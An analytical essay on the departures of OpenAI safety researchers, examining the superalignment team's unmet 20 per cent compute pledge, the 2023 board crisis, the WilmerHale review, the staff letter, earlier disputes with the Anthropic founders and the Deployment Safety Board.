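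One person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The person said it could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The table compares these readings, assuming that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year. For the last reading, it uses 1 per cent in each of the first three years.

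| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get four times as much in total as under either of the others. The gap is larger in the first year, at 20 units versus 1, and the team lasted less than a year. A researcher who joined expecting 20 units and received 1 would think OpenAI had broken its promise, while an executive using the last reading could reply that nothing was overdue.

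The pledge was also for a fixed amount of compute, not a share of whatever OpenAI had at a given moment. If the company's capacity doubled every year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and then 800, a fixed 20 units would be 20 per cent of the total in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth. At the start, the team's share could have been higher than 20 per cent, because the 100 units included chips on order. If only half of them were running in July 2023, handing over 20 units at once would have taken 40 per cent of the machines in use. Reported figures for the team's share of OpenAI's compute therefore cannot be compared directly with the 20 per cent in the pledge.

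### What the team received

The half-dozen people who told Kahn that the team never came close to the promised 20 per cent said OpenAI reassessed each group's compute budget every quarter, and that the superalignment team's regular budgets were far below the pledge. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chip capacity for new projects, but the same people said executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

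A few days earlier, a member of the team had similarly told TechCrunch, in a report that OODA Loop reproduced, that the team often could not get even a fraction of the compute it had been promised. This person may well have been one of Kahn's sources too, so the two reports may not be independent.

In a 2026 New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who had worked on the superalignment team or closely with it estimated its actual share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2 per cent. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When a team's chips are old, its share of the total number of chips overstates what it can do with them, and the largest experiments may not run on them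 at all.

The New Yorker estimate is a share of the company's compute, presumably at the time, not of the compute secured by July 2023. In the example, if OpenAI's capacity had meanwhile grown from 100 to 150 units, 1 to 2 per cent would be 1.5 to 3 units. That is far below the 20 units of the most generous reading and well below the 5 units of the middle one, but it does satisfy the last reading, which allows 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years. Kahn's source may have chosen those figures because they were roughly what the team was getting.

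When Leike complained about the shortage to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she did say this, it is more damaging to OpenAI than the percentages, because it implies that at least one of the people allocating the chips had never thought the promise could be kept. A company can also fall behind on a promise because demand for its products grows faster than expected, and then catch up. Leike, who had used the pledge to recruit researchers, later described it as "a pretty effective retention tool".

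### OpenAI's reply

Five senators cited Kahn's report and the original announcement in a letter to Altman on 22 July (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman repeated this the next day in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, writing of "at least 20%" for safety efforts "across the entire company".

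The reply is better supported than OpenAI's critics usually admit. In August 2023, long before anyone complained in public, Leike told Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that his researchers would develop a method and that another team, skilled at running things at scale, would use most of the compute on it. The four years also do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI has not strictly missed its deadline.

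But Kwon and Altman also widened the purpose of the pledge. OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, the control of systems much smarter than people, and had described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would include those existing efforts. Leike estimated in July 2023 that more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, were already working on the alignment of OpenAI's products in other teams. If their compute counted, OpenAI could have come much closer to 20 per cent without giving the superalignment team any more. The senators had made it easier to widen the pledge by asking about "research on AI safety" in general.

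Kwon's answer on compute did not say how much any team had used. OpenAI could have answered Kahn's sources with a single number, and its failure to do so counts somewhat against it, though companies often treat their compute as a trade secret. The sources who spoke to Kahn and to The New Yorker were mostly anonymous, and the two groups may overlap, but they had good reason to know how much compute the team had. The claim that the team received far less than most of its members expected is about as well established as an unsworn claim can be. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written.

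The Musk trial did little to settle the question of the team's compute, although several well-placed witnesses testified. Murati's recorded testimony did not concern that question but Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). WIRED reported that when the judge asked Sutskever how more compute had helped OpenAI, he compared the effect to "the difference between an ant and a cat". He was describing OpenAI's progress as a whole, but the comparison helps explain why a team restricted to a small share would feel it could do little. Rosie Campbell came closest to the subject when she agreed under cross-examination that commercial AI products needed computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to the local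 news site Piedmont Exedra. Leike is unlikely to have agreed, since he planned to use as much computing power as he usefully could.

### Whether the crisis caused the shortage

The people who spoke to Kahn thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. According to one former employee, he told a company-wide meeting that within a few years nearly everyone at OpenAI would have to switch to safety work. Few others at the company could have said that and expected staff to take it seriously. Leike remained, but his complaint to Murati evidently had no effect.

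Yet Sutskever's influence had not secured the promised compute before the crisis. When the directors dismissed Altman, the team had existed for more than four months, long enough for at least one quarterly budget, and Sutskever had been at the height of his formal power throughout. If the team never received anything close to 20 per cent, it did not receive it in those months either, so the crisis cannot explain why OpenAI initially failed to deliver the compute.

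The board crisis could still explain why the team's shortage of computing power became worse. Five of Kahn's sources said that it did after the confrontation between Altman and the board, while a sixth said the team had had these problems from the start. Both accounts allow for a shortage before November, so they differ only on whether the crisis made it noticeably worse. The five-to-one split is weak evidence because all six sources are anonymous, but Leike also wrote in his farewell posts that getting research done had become harder over the preceding few months.

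The New Yorker account does not date Leike's conversation with Murati. It places Sutskever's growing alarm and his speech to the staff "around this time", which suggests that the conversation took place before the crisis, because Sutskever was largely absent afterwards. This is weak evidence, but Murati's reported words apply to the whole period of the pledge whenever she said them, because if the commitment had never been realistic, it was already unrealistic in July 2023.

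If the shortage did worsen after November, it may have had causes other than the loss of Sutskever. In July 2023, Leike did not think any of the team's methods were ready to run at scale. The team would have wanted more chips as its projects matured, so it could have run short even if executives had kept its allocation the same. OpenAI was also using the same kind of hardware to train new models and serve a fast-growing number of customers. Either of these demands could have caused a shortage in early 2024 even if Sutskever had still been at work, although he might have secured some more computing power for the team.

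The little that is known about the refusals does not fit well with the idea that Altman's side denied the team computing power to punish Sutskever. Murati took part in the refusals, and she was unlikely to take revenge on Altman's behalf because she had supplied most of the material for Sutskever's memo against him. Revenge can't be excluded, since she had later backed Altman's return and others were involved in the decisions. But executives who wanted the chips for products, and who no longer had to answer to a chief scientist for taking them, would have done the same without a grudge.

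No one has given figures for the team's compute before and after the crisis, so the size of the effect is a guess. If the team's share fell from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, for example, its members would have lost half their compute and had good reason to say that things had become much worse. But most of the gap between their share and 20 per cent would have existed before Altman's removal. Something like this seems the most likely reading of the sources taken together, because the five sources and the sixth could then all be telling the truth.

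### What the shortage did to the research

The team kept working after the crisis, and in December 2023 it published a paper on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Collin Burns led the project, and Leike had described an early version of it to Filan that July. Since no systems more capable than people existed yet, the researchers used a small model in the role of the human. They sorted existing problems into easy ones, which the small model got right, and harder ones, then looked for ways to improve a large model's accuracy on both. Most of the work presumably dates from before November, so the paper is poor evidence of how the team was doing that winter.

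One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, without naming any. This is plausible, because Leike most favoured methods that improve with more compute, and a team with 1 or 2 per cent of the company's chips could hardly have tried them on its largest models. But the only evidence that research stalled is this source's account and Leike's own complaint, and neither gave an example of an experiment that the team planned and had to abandon.

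The evidence that stalled research led to resignations is similarly narrow. It is strong for Leike, who mentioned compute himself when he left, but Kahn's sources did not connect any other resignation to a refused request. The team also grew from about 20 people in July 2023, when Leike hoped for perhaps 30 by the end of the year, to about 25 when OpenAI disbanded it, even though several had left or been dismissed by then. OpenAI was evidently still willing to pay researchers' salaries, though much less willing to give them chips.

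### Which explanation the shortage supports

Most of the shortage supports the explanation that researchers left over substantive disagreements about safety. Allocating chips to a safety team is a decision about safety, and OpenAI seems to have chosen a small number from the outset. A researcher who resigned because 1 or 2 per cent was too little to do the job would have had the same complaint if the board had never fired Altman.

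The team's losses after November 2023 are harder to classify. If the team lost half of its compute because Sutskever was absent, the crisis helped to cause any resignation over that loss. But this would not require a breakdown of trust, as the trust explanation does. Leike could have believed everything Altman told him and still have been unable to run his experiments because the one colleague who could get him chips was at home. The crisis would then have harmed the team by removing an advocate. People who attribute the departures to the crisis often have this effect in mind, and it is real, but it is different from researchers losing faith in their leaders.

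The broken promise almost certainly damaged trust. OpenAI had publicly announced the 20 per cent commitment and used it to recruit. A researcher who later heard that it had never been realistic would have reason to doubt the company's other assurances, including those about how it would behave when its models became dangerous. But OpenAI made the promise in July 2023, four months before the board crisis, so this distrust belongs with the earlier disagreements about safety unless the crisis led researchers to see the promise as empty.

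If Altman had stayed in his post that November, Sutskever would probably have kept arguing for the team and won it somewhat more compute, though far less than the 20 units out of 100 in the example. Leike might have tolerated that for longer than he did, but it is hard to believe he would have done so for the full four years, because the plan required far more compute towards the end and the person who controlled the supply had reportedly told him to stop asking.

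### The end of the team

Kahn reported that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Officially, however, the company said that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

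If so, it began before Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in mid-May. Leike may then have resigned from a team that OpenAI was already dispersing, and the usual account, that the team collapsed because its leaders left, would partly reverse cause and effect. OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the change as planned, but what Kahn's sources described is consistent with a slow merger of the team into other groups, followed by a formal announcement once both leaders had gone.

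Altman and Brockman set out the new approach in their public reply to Leike, writing of a "very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". It put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was currently developing than on theoretical methods for controlling more powerful future ones. There are respectable arguments for this, and Leike himself had said that his team's methods should prove useful on the next model. But OpenAI had set up the team to work on problems that current models did not yet pose, and in the new arrangement no group had that as its main task.

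Campbell's testimony seems to conflict with this chronology. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both her own team, AGI Readiness, and the superalignment team. The reports from May 2024 and OpenAI's own statement that month are much better evidence for the date, so Campbell or the reporter probably confused two events. She also said that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but she could not find one that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left.

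Some former members of the superalignment team may have reached the same conclusion. By late August 2024, nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left OpenAI, according to an estimate by Kokotajlo reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his count covered more than one team. Goldman named eight people who had left since OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team. They included John Schulman, who had taken over alignment from Leike, and Burns, who had led the work on weak models supervising strong ones. Burns's reassignment could not have lasted much more than three months.

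## How the failed removal changed confidence in OpenAI's oversight

Several of the people who left in 2024, such as Kokotajlo, Campbell and Brundage, worked outside the superalignment team and had never relied on Sutskever for chips. The crisis could still have affected them, because the whole staff had watched OpenAI's main safeguard fail. The nonprofit board had the formal power to stop the chief executive if he endangered the mission, but when the directors tried to remove Altman, most of them lost their own seats instead. A researcher could conclude that nobody at OpenAI could stop Altman, regardless of how they felt about him or Sutskever.

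### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes the choice such a researcher faces. People who think their organisation is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Those who expect complaints to work have a reason to put off leaving. If they stop expecting that, some will leave even though the problem is no worse than before. Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality are often both the loudest complainers and the first to leave, so an organisation can lose its best critics early.

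At OpenAI, a complaint could go no higher than the board. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023, Leike e-mailed directors to say that the company was putting products and revenue ahead of safety. Aschenbrenner sent directors his memo about security. Murati has said that "the board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing." Sutskever also raised his concerns in a memo, and the board responded with the strongest measure available to it, removing Altman.

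The failed removal could matter even to someone whose view of Altman had not changed. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI's executives will one day try to release something catastrophic, and that the board would stop them half the time. That leaves a 5 per cent risk. After November 2023 she still puts the chance of an attempt at 10 per cent, but she expects the board to succeed only one time in ten. By her estimate, the risk she is helping to create is now 9 per cent.

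The evidence that researchers counted on the board in this way is indirect. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) lists the nonprofit's control of the company among the steps OpenAI took to show that it was acting responsibly. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors". Altman himself had said that the board should be able to fire him. Safety researchers probably gave all this some weight, but those who had joined for OpenAI's high pay, talented colleagues and access to the best models had less confidence in the board to lose.

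Salib, a law professor, also observes that OpenAI was arguably the best place from which to warn others when a truly dangerous system arrived. He concludes that people like Leike and Kokotajlo would give up such a position only if OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety work. That doesn't quite follow, because a warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. A researcher might have left because nobody seemed able to, even if OpenAI was spending as much on safety as before.

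Still, a researcher who was content with OpenAI's safety work would be unlikely to resign because the directors were weak. The failed removal is therefore more likely to have turned existing disagreements into resignations than to have created new disagreements. In such cases, distrust of OpenAI's oversight and disagreement about its safety work both contributed to the resignation.

### The choice of new directors

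Bret Taylor's appointment to the board did not surprise the staff, because the signatories of the employee letter had suggested him and Will Hurd, a former congressman, as two new "lead independent directors". In a message that OpenAI published on 29 November 2023, after his return, Altman thanked Taylor, Hurd, Larry Summers and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. Chesky had advised Altman during those days. A sceptical employee could have noticed that Altman was also thanking Taylor and Summers, two of the three directors who would now supervise him.

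Later disclosures made the choice look worse. During the negotiations, Altman texted Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, to propose "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo", with Taylor to handle the investigation, which is almost exactly what happened. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. According to WIRED, the Microsoft group vetoed at least two of them and one later joined the board, though Nadella described the group's input as suggestions. McCauley testified that when the board had considered Taylor for a seat earlier, she had been concerned about his deference to Altman.

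So Altman and OpenAI's largest investor both had a say in who would oversee him. But few researchers are likely to have known about the texts or the vetoes in early 2024, so these details are better evidence of how good the oversight was than of why anyone resigned. The outgoing directors also got something from the settlement. They had agreed to leave only if there was an investigation, and D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, kept his seat.

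Taylor promised the staff a board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy". In March 2024, OpenAI announced three more directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI did not mention any work on AI safety when it introduced them.

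Campbell's worry that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones was therefore reasonable. The board had lost Toner, who worked on AI policy, and Sutskever, who led the superalignment team. Campbell is the clearest example of a safety researcher who testified to losing some confidence in the board. Yet she stayed for another year, until she learned that OpenAI would close her team. The change of directors may have made her less willing to look for a way to stay, but it was evidently not enough to make her leave.

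### The WilmerHale review

The promised investigation could have restored some confidence. On 8 December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which had led internal investigations of Enron and WorldCom. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was over, that the board had "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board.

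According to OpenAI's published summary of the findings, WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

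This cleared Altman only in a limited sense, though many readers took it as an acquittal. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal meant only that the directors could have kept him. The rest of the summary was discouraging for a researcher wondering whether the board could restrain a chief executive. By the new board's account, the directors had used a power they had, in good faith, and had truthfully told the public why, yet most of them lost their seats. The review found fault with how they acted, so a more careful board might have done better, but the summary did not explain how a future board would withstand a threat by the staff to leave.

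The lack of a report caused more resentment. Many executives had expected extensive findings, because OpenAI was a charity and the dismissal had been so public. When Uber's board hired an outside firm to investigate the company in 2017, the firm released a 13-page summary, while OpenAI released about 800 words. People involved in the inquiry have said that WilmerHale never wrote a report and briefed Taylor and Summers orally instead. One person close to the inquiry said this was partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor has said that the briefings left "no need for a formal written report."

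Many current and former employees said they were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design seemed to limit transparency, and some said the investigators did not at first contact important figures at the company. One employee who was interviewed complained that the lawyers cared only about "what happened during the board drama, and not the history of his integrity". Other staff were reluctant to talk because they felt the firm had not done enough to protect their anonymity. Some of the lawyers replied that the review was independent and careful and had "followed the facts wherever they led", and Taylor called it "thorough and independent".

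OpenAI describes a broader investigation than the employee remembered. It says WilmerHale examined the management and governance problems that staff and others had raised with the old board, along with further issues the firm found itself. But one witness hears only the questions put to him, and a firm can cover a subject through documents without asking every witness about it. A written report would have settled the matter. Without one, employees had to accept the conclusions on the word of two directors whom Altman had helped to choose, though the lack of a report is not evidence that the conclusions were wrong.

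Even several of the other directors responsible for supervising Altman may never have heard the full evidence about his dismissal. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", and the contradiction is unresolved.

Alongside the review, the board adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a committee on mission and strategy, and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline was useful to employees who had seen a specific rule broken, but less useful to those with complaints about Altman, because the board that set it up had just declared its full confidence in him.

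Taylor still defended that judgment at the Musk trial in May 2026, where he testified that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members" and had exceeded his expectations in expanding the company, WIRED reported. As an example, he said that Altman, who owned a stake in Reddit, had recused himself from approving OpenAI's 2024 deal with the website, although he had stepped in to calm the negotiations when they risked turning into a lawsuit. Taylor had by then chaired the board for more than two years, so he was well placed to judge how Altman treated it. But he had also overseen the review and supported Altman ever since, and would have looked foolish saying anything else. His testimony is evidence that Altman had better relations with the new board than with the old one. It came too late to reassure the researchers who left in 2024, and it is weak evidence of whether Altman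 was candid with people lower down in the company.

### The dispute over the chip venture

One dispute over Altman's candour with his own safety staff arose while WilmerHale was still investigating. In the autumn of 2023 he had quietly begun recruiting for a venture, later known as ChipCo, in which Gulf states would put tens of billions of dollars into chip factories and data centres. A member of the old board understood that he did this without the directors' knowledge. In February 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* described a much larger version costing five to seven trillion dollars. Many OpenAI employees first learned of the plan from the newspaper, and Leike recalled that "everyone was, like, 'Wait, what?'"

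The plan mattered to safety researchers because chips limit how fast a company can build more powerful models. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike, who ran the most prominent of those teams, sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the plan.

Staff who heard Altman say "looped in" would probably have thought that someone responsible for safety had looked at the plan and not objected, and Leike clearly thought they might take it that way. Altman's statement may still have been accurate, since the phrase can mean only that somebody has been told about a plan, and he may have mentioned the venture to people on other safety teams. The incident also resembled the GPT-4 Turbo episode in Sutskever's memo.

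Altman had started on the venture before his removal, and he would very likely have pursued it, and annoyed Leike, even if the directors had never acted. But Leike's options for raising concerns had changed. In 2023 he had written to directors when he thought OpenAI was going off course. By February 2024 the two directors most interested in safety had gone, and the other three were waiting for a law firm to tell them whether to keep Altman. Leike took the matter up with Altman directly. This is only weak evidence that he had given up on the board, because he may have thought it was the decent way to handle the dispute.

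### Why safety staff signed the letter

The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter asking the directors to resign by the end of Monday 20 November. Only 23 had not, so most of those who worked on safety in any form must have signed. This makes it harder to argue that safety researchers valued the board's power to stop Altman.

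Campbell was one of them. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report from May 2026, she told the jury that she signed only because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Altman's return seemed to her "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". She gave this explanation two and a half years later as a witness for Musk, and it reflects well on her. But she also testified that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, so she was not just saying what Musk wanted to hear. Her fear was also reasonable, since Microsoft had offered everyone a job and the directors had not explained how OpenAI would survive without its staff.

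Others had money at stake, since employees were about to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of 86 billion dollars. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Within hours of his removal, Thrive put the investment on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes one employee who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that huge sums of money and equity depended on the outcome. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff". According to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*, Microsoft's offer was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would make up for lost equity.

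Wccftech reports that some employees also felt pressured to sign, and that colleagues called and messaged those who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is second-hand, but it fits the mood of that weekend. The signatures were also public, and a commenter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that if Altman returned, the missing names would form a short list of people who did not like the boss. The commenter had no inside knowledge, but by Aschenbrenner's account, a lawyer for OpenAI later asked him what he had been doing during the crisis.

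The signatories also had not seen Sutskever's memo, and the directors had given them no examples of what Altman had done. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive the directors had just chosen, said publicly that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Employees who believed him had no reason to think that signing meant siding against safety.

Employees could therefore have signed the letter because they admired Altman, feared Microsoft, wanted a pending share sale to go ahead, felt pressure from a friend or were angry at the directors' silence. Only admiration implies trust in him. Someone who signed in November and resigned over a loss of trust in May could have done both without being inconsistent or changing her mind.

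Staff also learned from the letter that threatening to leave together worked. In Hirschman's terms, this was voice backed by a threat of exit, which he argued makes complaints much harder to ignore. The letter succeeded because nearly everyone signed it. A team of about twenty safety researchers could never make a threat on that scale, though OpenAI's reported attempt to win Sutskever back suggests that the company feared losing them.

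### Leike's position and the idea of two camps

That Monday, Leike, the head of alignment, posted that he had worked through the weekend on the crisis and that the board should resign. But he did not sign the demand for Altman's return, as Fast Company Middle East noted when he left the following May. He must have known that the board's resignation and Altman's return would have been hard to get separately that week.

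Aschenbrenner took nearly the same position. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. The signatories had asked for two independent directors, so he may have meant that two were not enough, or that the people they suggested were too close to Altman.

Sutskever started the removal and then signed the letter. Leike, whose job was safety, publicly turned against the directors. Lilian Weng, who later became vice-president for research and safety, was among the first dozen signatories. Their positions suggest that they did not see the week as a fight over safety, and do not fit the popular story in which a safety camp tried to remove Altman, lost to a commercial camp and then left. Some of them may have lost confidence in OpenAI's oversight because the directors handled the removal so badly, rather than because Altman survived it. The crisis would still have caused that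 loss of trust, but most of the blame would fall on the board.

Refusing to sign the employee letter is stronger evidence of a person's views than signing it, because refusing took some nerve. When about 700 of the 770 employees had signed, only five of the nine people still at OpenAI who had worked on a 2023 paper about interpreting how language models work internally had done so. In a random group of nine employees, about eight would have signed, and the chance of five or fewer was roughly one in 200. This calculation overstates the case, because colleagues influence one another and some of the four may have signed later. But it suggests that doubts about the letter were more common among researchers close to safety work than across the company.

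Leike was one of the four, and so was William Saunders, who left in February 2024. Sutskever, Weng and Campbell signed, and they had also left by the end of 2024.

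## Safety disputes that did not depend on the crisis

Researchers' views of the directors did not reliably predict whether they would leave. A simpler explanation is that they left over long-running disagreements about safety. OpenAI's safety staff had argued with its leaders for years about how much care the technology needed, and some had already left over it. The arguments continued after November 2023 on much the same subjects. If this explanation is right, the board crisis was one episode in a longer dispute, and most of the departures would have happened without it.

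### The departures of 2020

OpenAI had already lost a group of safety-minded researchers before anyone tried to remove its chief executive. Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, left in 2020 with his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic.

Their quarrel with Altman went back to Microsoft's first investment in 2019. According to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article, as quoted on the blog thezvi, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands for the deal. His top demand was to preserve the "merge-and-assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and help it if that project had similar values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The clause was meant to prevent a race in which each side cuts corners.

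Altman agreed to the demand. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. An investor who stood to profit from OpenAI's success could now stop it from giving up the race. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to him. Altman says he does not remember this. (In November 2023 the directors discussed a merger of roughly this kind, with the company Amodei had founded.)

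Relations then got worse. Amodei's notes describe a meeting some months later at which Altman told him and Daniela that he had heard on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said it. One person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied making the accusation, and that Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman says he accused the two only of "political behavior".

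Amodei's complaint about caution was that OpenAI had weakened its commitment not to race. Altman could reasonably have thought it acceptable to give Microsoft a veto it might never use in exchange for money OpenAI badly needed. Amodei's complaint about honesty was that Altman had denied what was in the contract. The disputed clause concerned the first demand on a list Altman had accepted, so he is less likely to have forgotten it, though people do forget clauses in long contracts. Most of the story comes from Amodei, who now runs a competitor, but Altman has denied it only weakly, saying he cannot recall the argument over the veto.

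For the people who left, complaints about safety and about Altman's lack of openness were closely connected. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes a fundamental disagreement between Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's executives over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. Amodei took it very seriously. He therefore saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal as a danger to humanity, whereas someone who expected AI to be an ordinary product might have seen it as typical of a Silicon Valley executive.

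Some early disputes did not involve honesty. Before Amodei left, OpenAI's executives considered a fundraising scheme, known internally as the "countries plan", that would have played governments off against one another. Jack Clark, then the policy director, said Brockman wanted to create a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation felt it had to give OpenAI money. The staff knew what the plan was and thought it reckless. The executives raised the idea with at least one potential donor but dropped it, apparently because several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he was not serious.

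The 2020 departures show that OpenAI could lose senior people over safety and trust without a board crisis. They are weaker evidence of how many people would have left in 2024 without one, because Amodei and his colleagues could start a rival company together, which few researchers can do, and less senior staff might have needed a bigger shock. Hao's chapter suggests that the 2020 departures did not leave OpenAI with a more contented safety staff, because a growing AI safety movement refilled the safety teams in 2021 and 2022. The movement's online forums encouraged members to join companies that they thought needed watching. People who take a job partly to watch their employer are presumably readier than most to object, and perhaps to leave.

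Hao also describes a lasting grievance among safety staff. Several techniques behind OpenAI's commercial success, including training models on people's ratings of their answers, had begun as safety projects. Many of the researchers most worried about AI felt that Altman was using their work for the opposite of what they had intended. They would have resented this whatever the directors did.

### The Deployment Safety Board

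Two later disputes concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. In a paper for that year's AI safety summit in Britain, Microsoft (2023) called the DSB a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI and dated its processes to 2021, though it is often described as an internal OpenAI committee.

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or before its use in another product. Staff at both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The DSB reviewed these documents, and Microsoft did a further review once the model was part of a product. No law required this process. Microsoft said that several advanced models, including GPT-4, had gone through it by the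 autumn of 2023.

Kokotajlo was less impressed, saying in a *New York Times* report reprinted by the NZ Herald that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean either that most models were ready when they reached the DSB or that the review was a formality. How OpenAI's leaders reacted when someone skipped the review, or proposed to, is better evidence of which was true.

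### The test in India

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot reached the front page of *The New York Times* after it called itself Sydney and produced declarations of love for one of the paper's columnists. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier.

Kokotajlo later said these users had been part of a quiet Microsoft test in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed the test version of Bing contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the DSB's approval. The DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this and said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020,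 "based on earlier models".

Later evidence supports Kokotajlo. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell told the jury in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. Farrow and Marantz also report that Microsoft released an early model there without completing a required review. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told them that it "just was kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's statement to Semafor could still be true, since a test that began on older models in 2020 could have moved to a newer one two years later.

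Microsoft broke the rule, and the complaint against OpenAI's leaders is that they tolerated the breach. OpenAI may have been the more careful company. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on unreleased GPT-4.

The disagreement about caution was over how strictly to enforce a new rule. Campbell said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". One could reply that it would have been disproportionate to delay an important launch over a missed review that had done little harm. Both views are reasonable.

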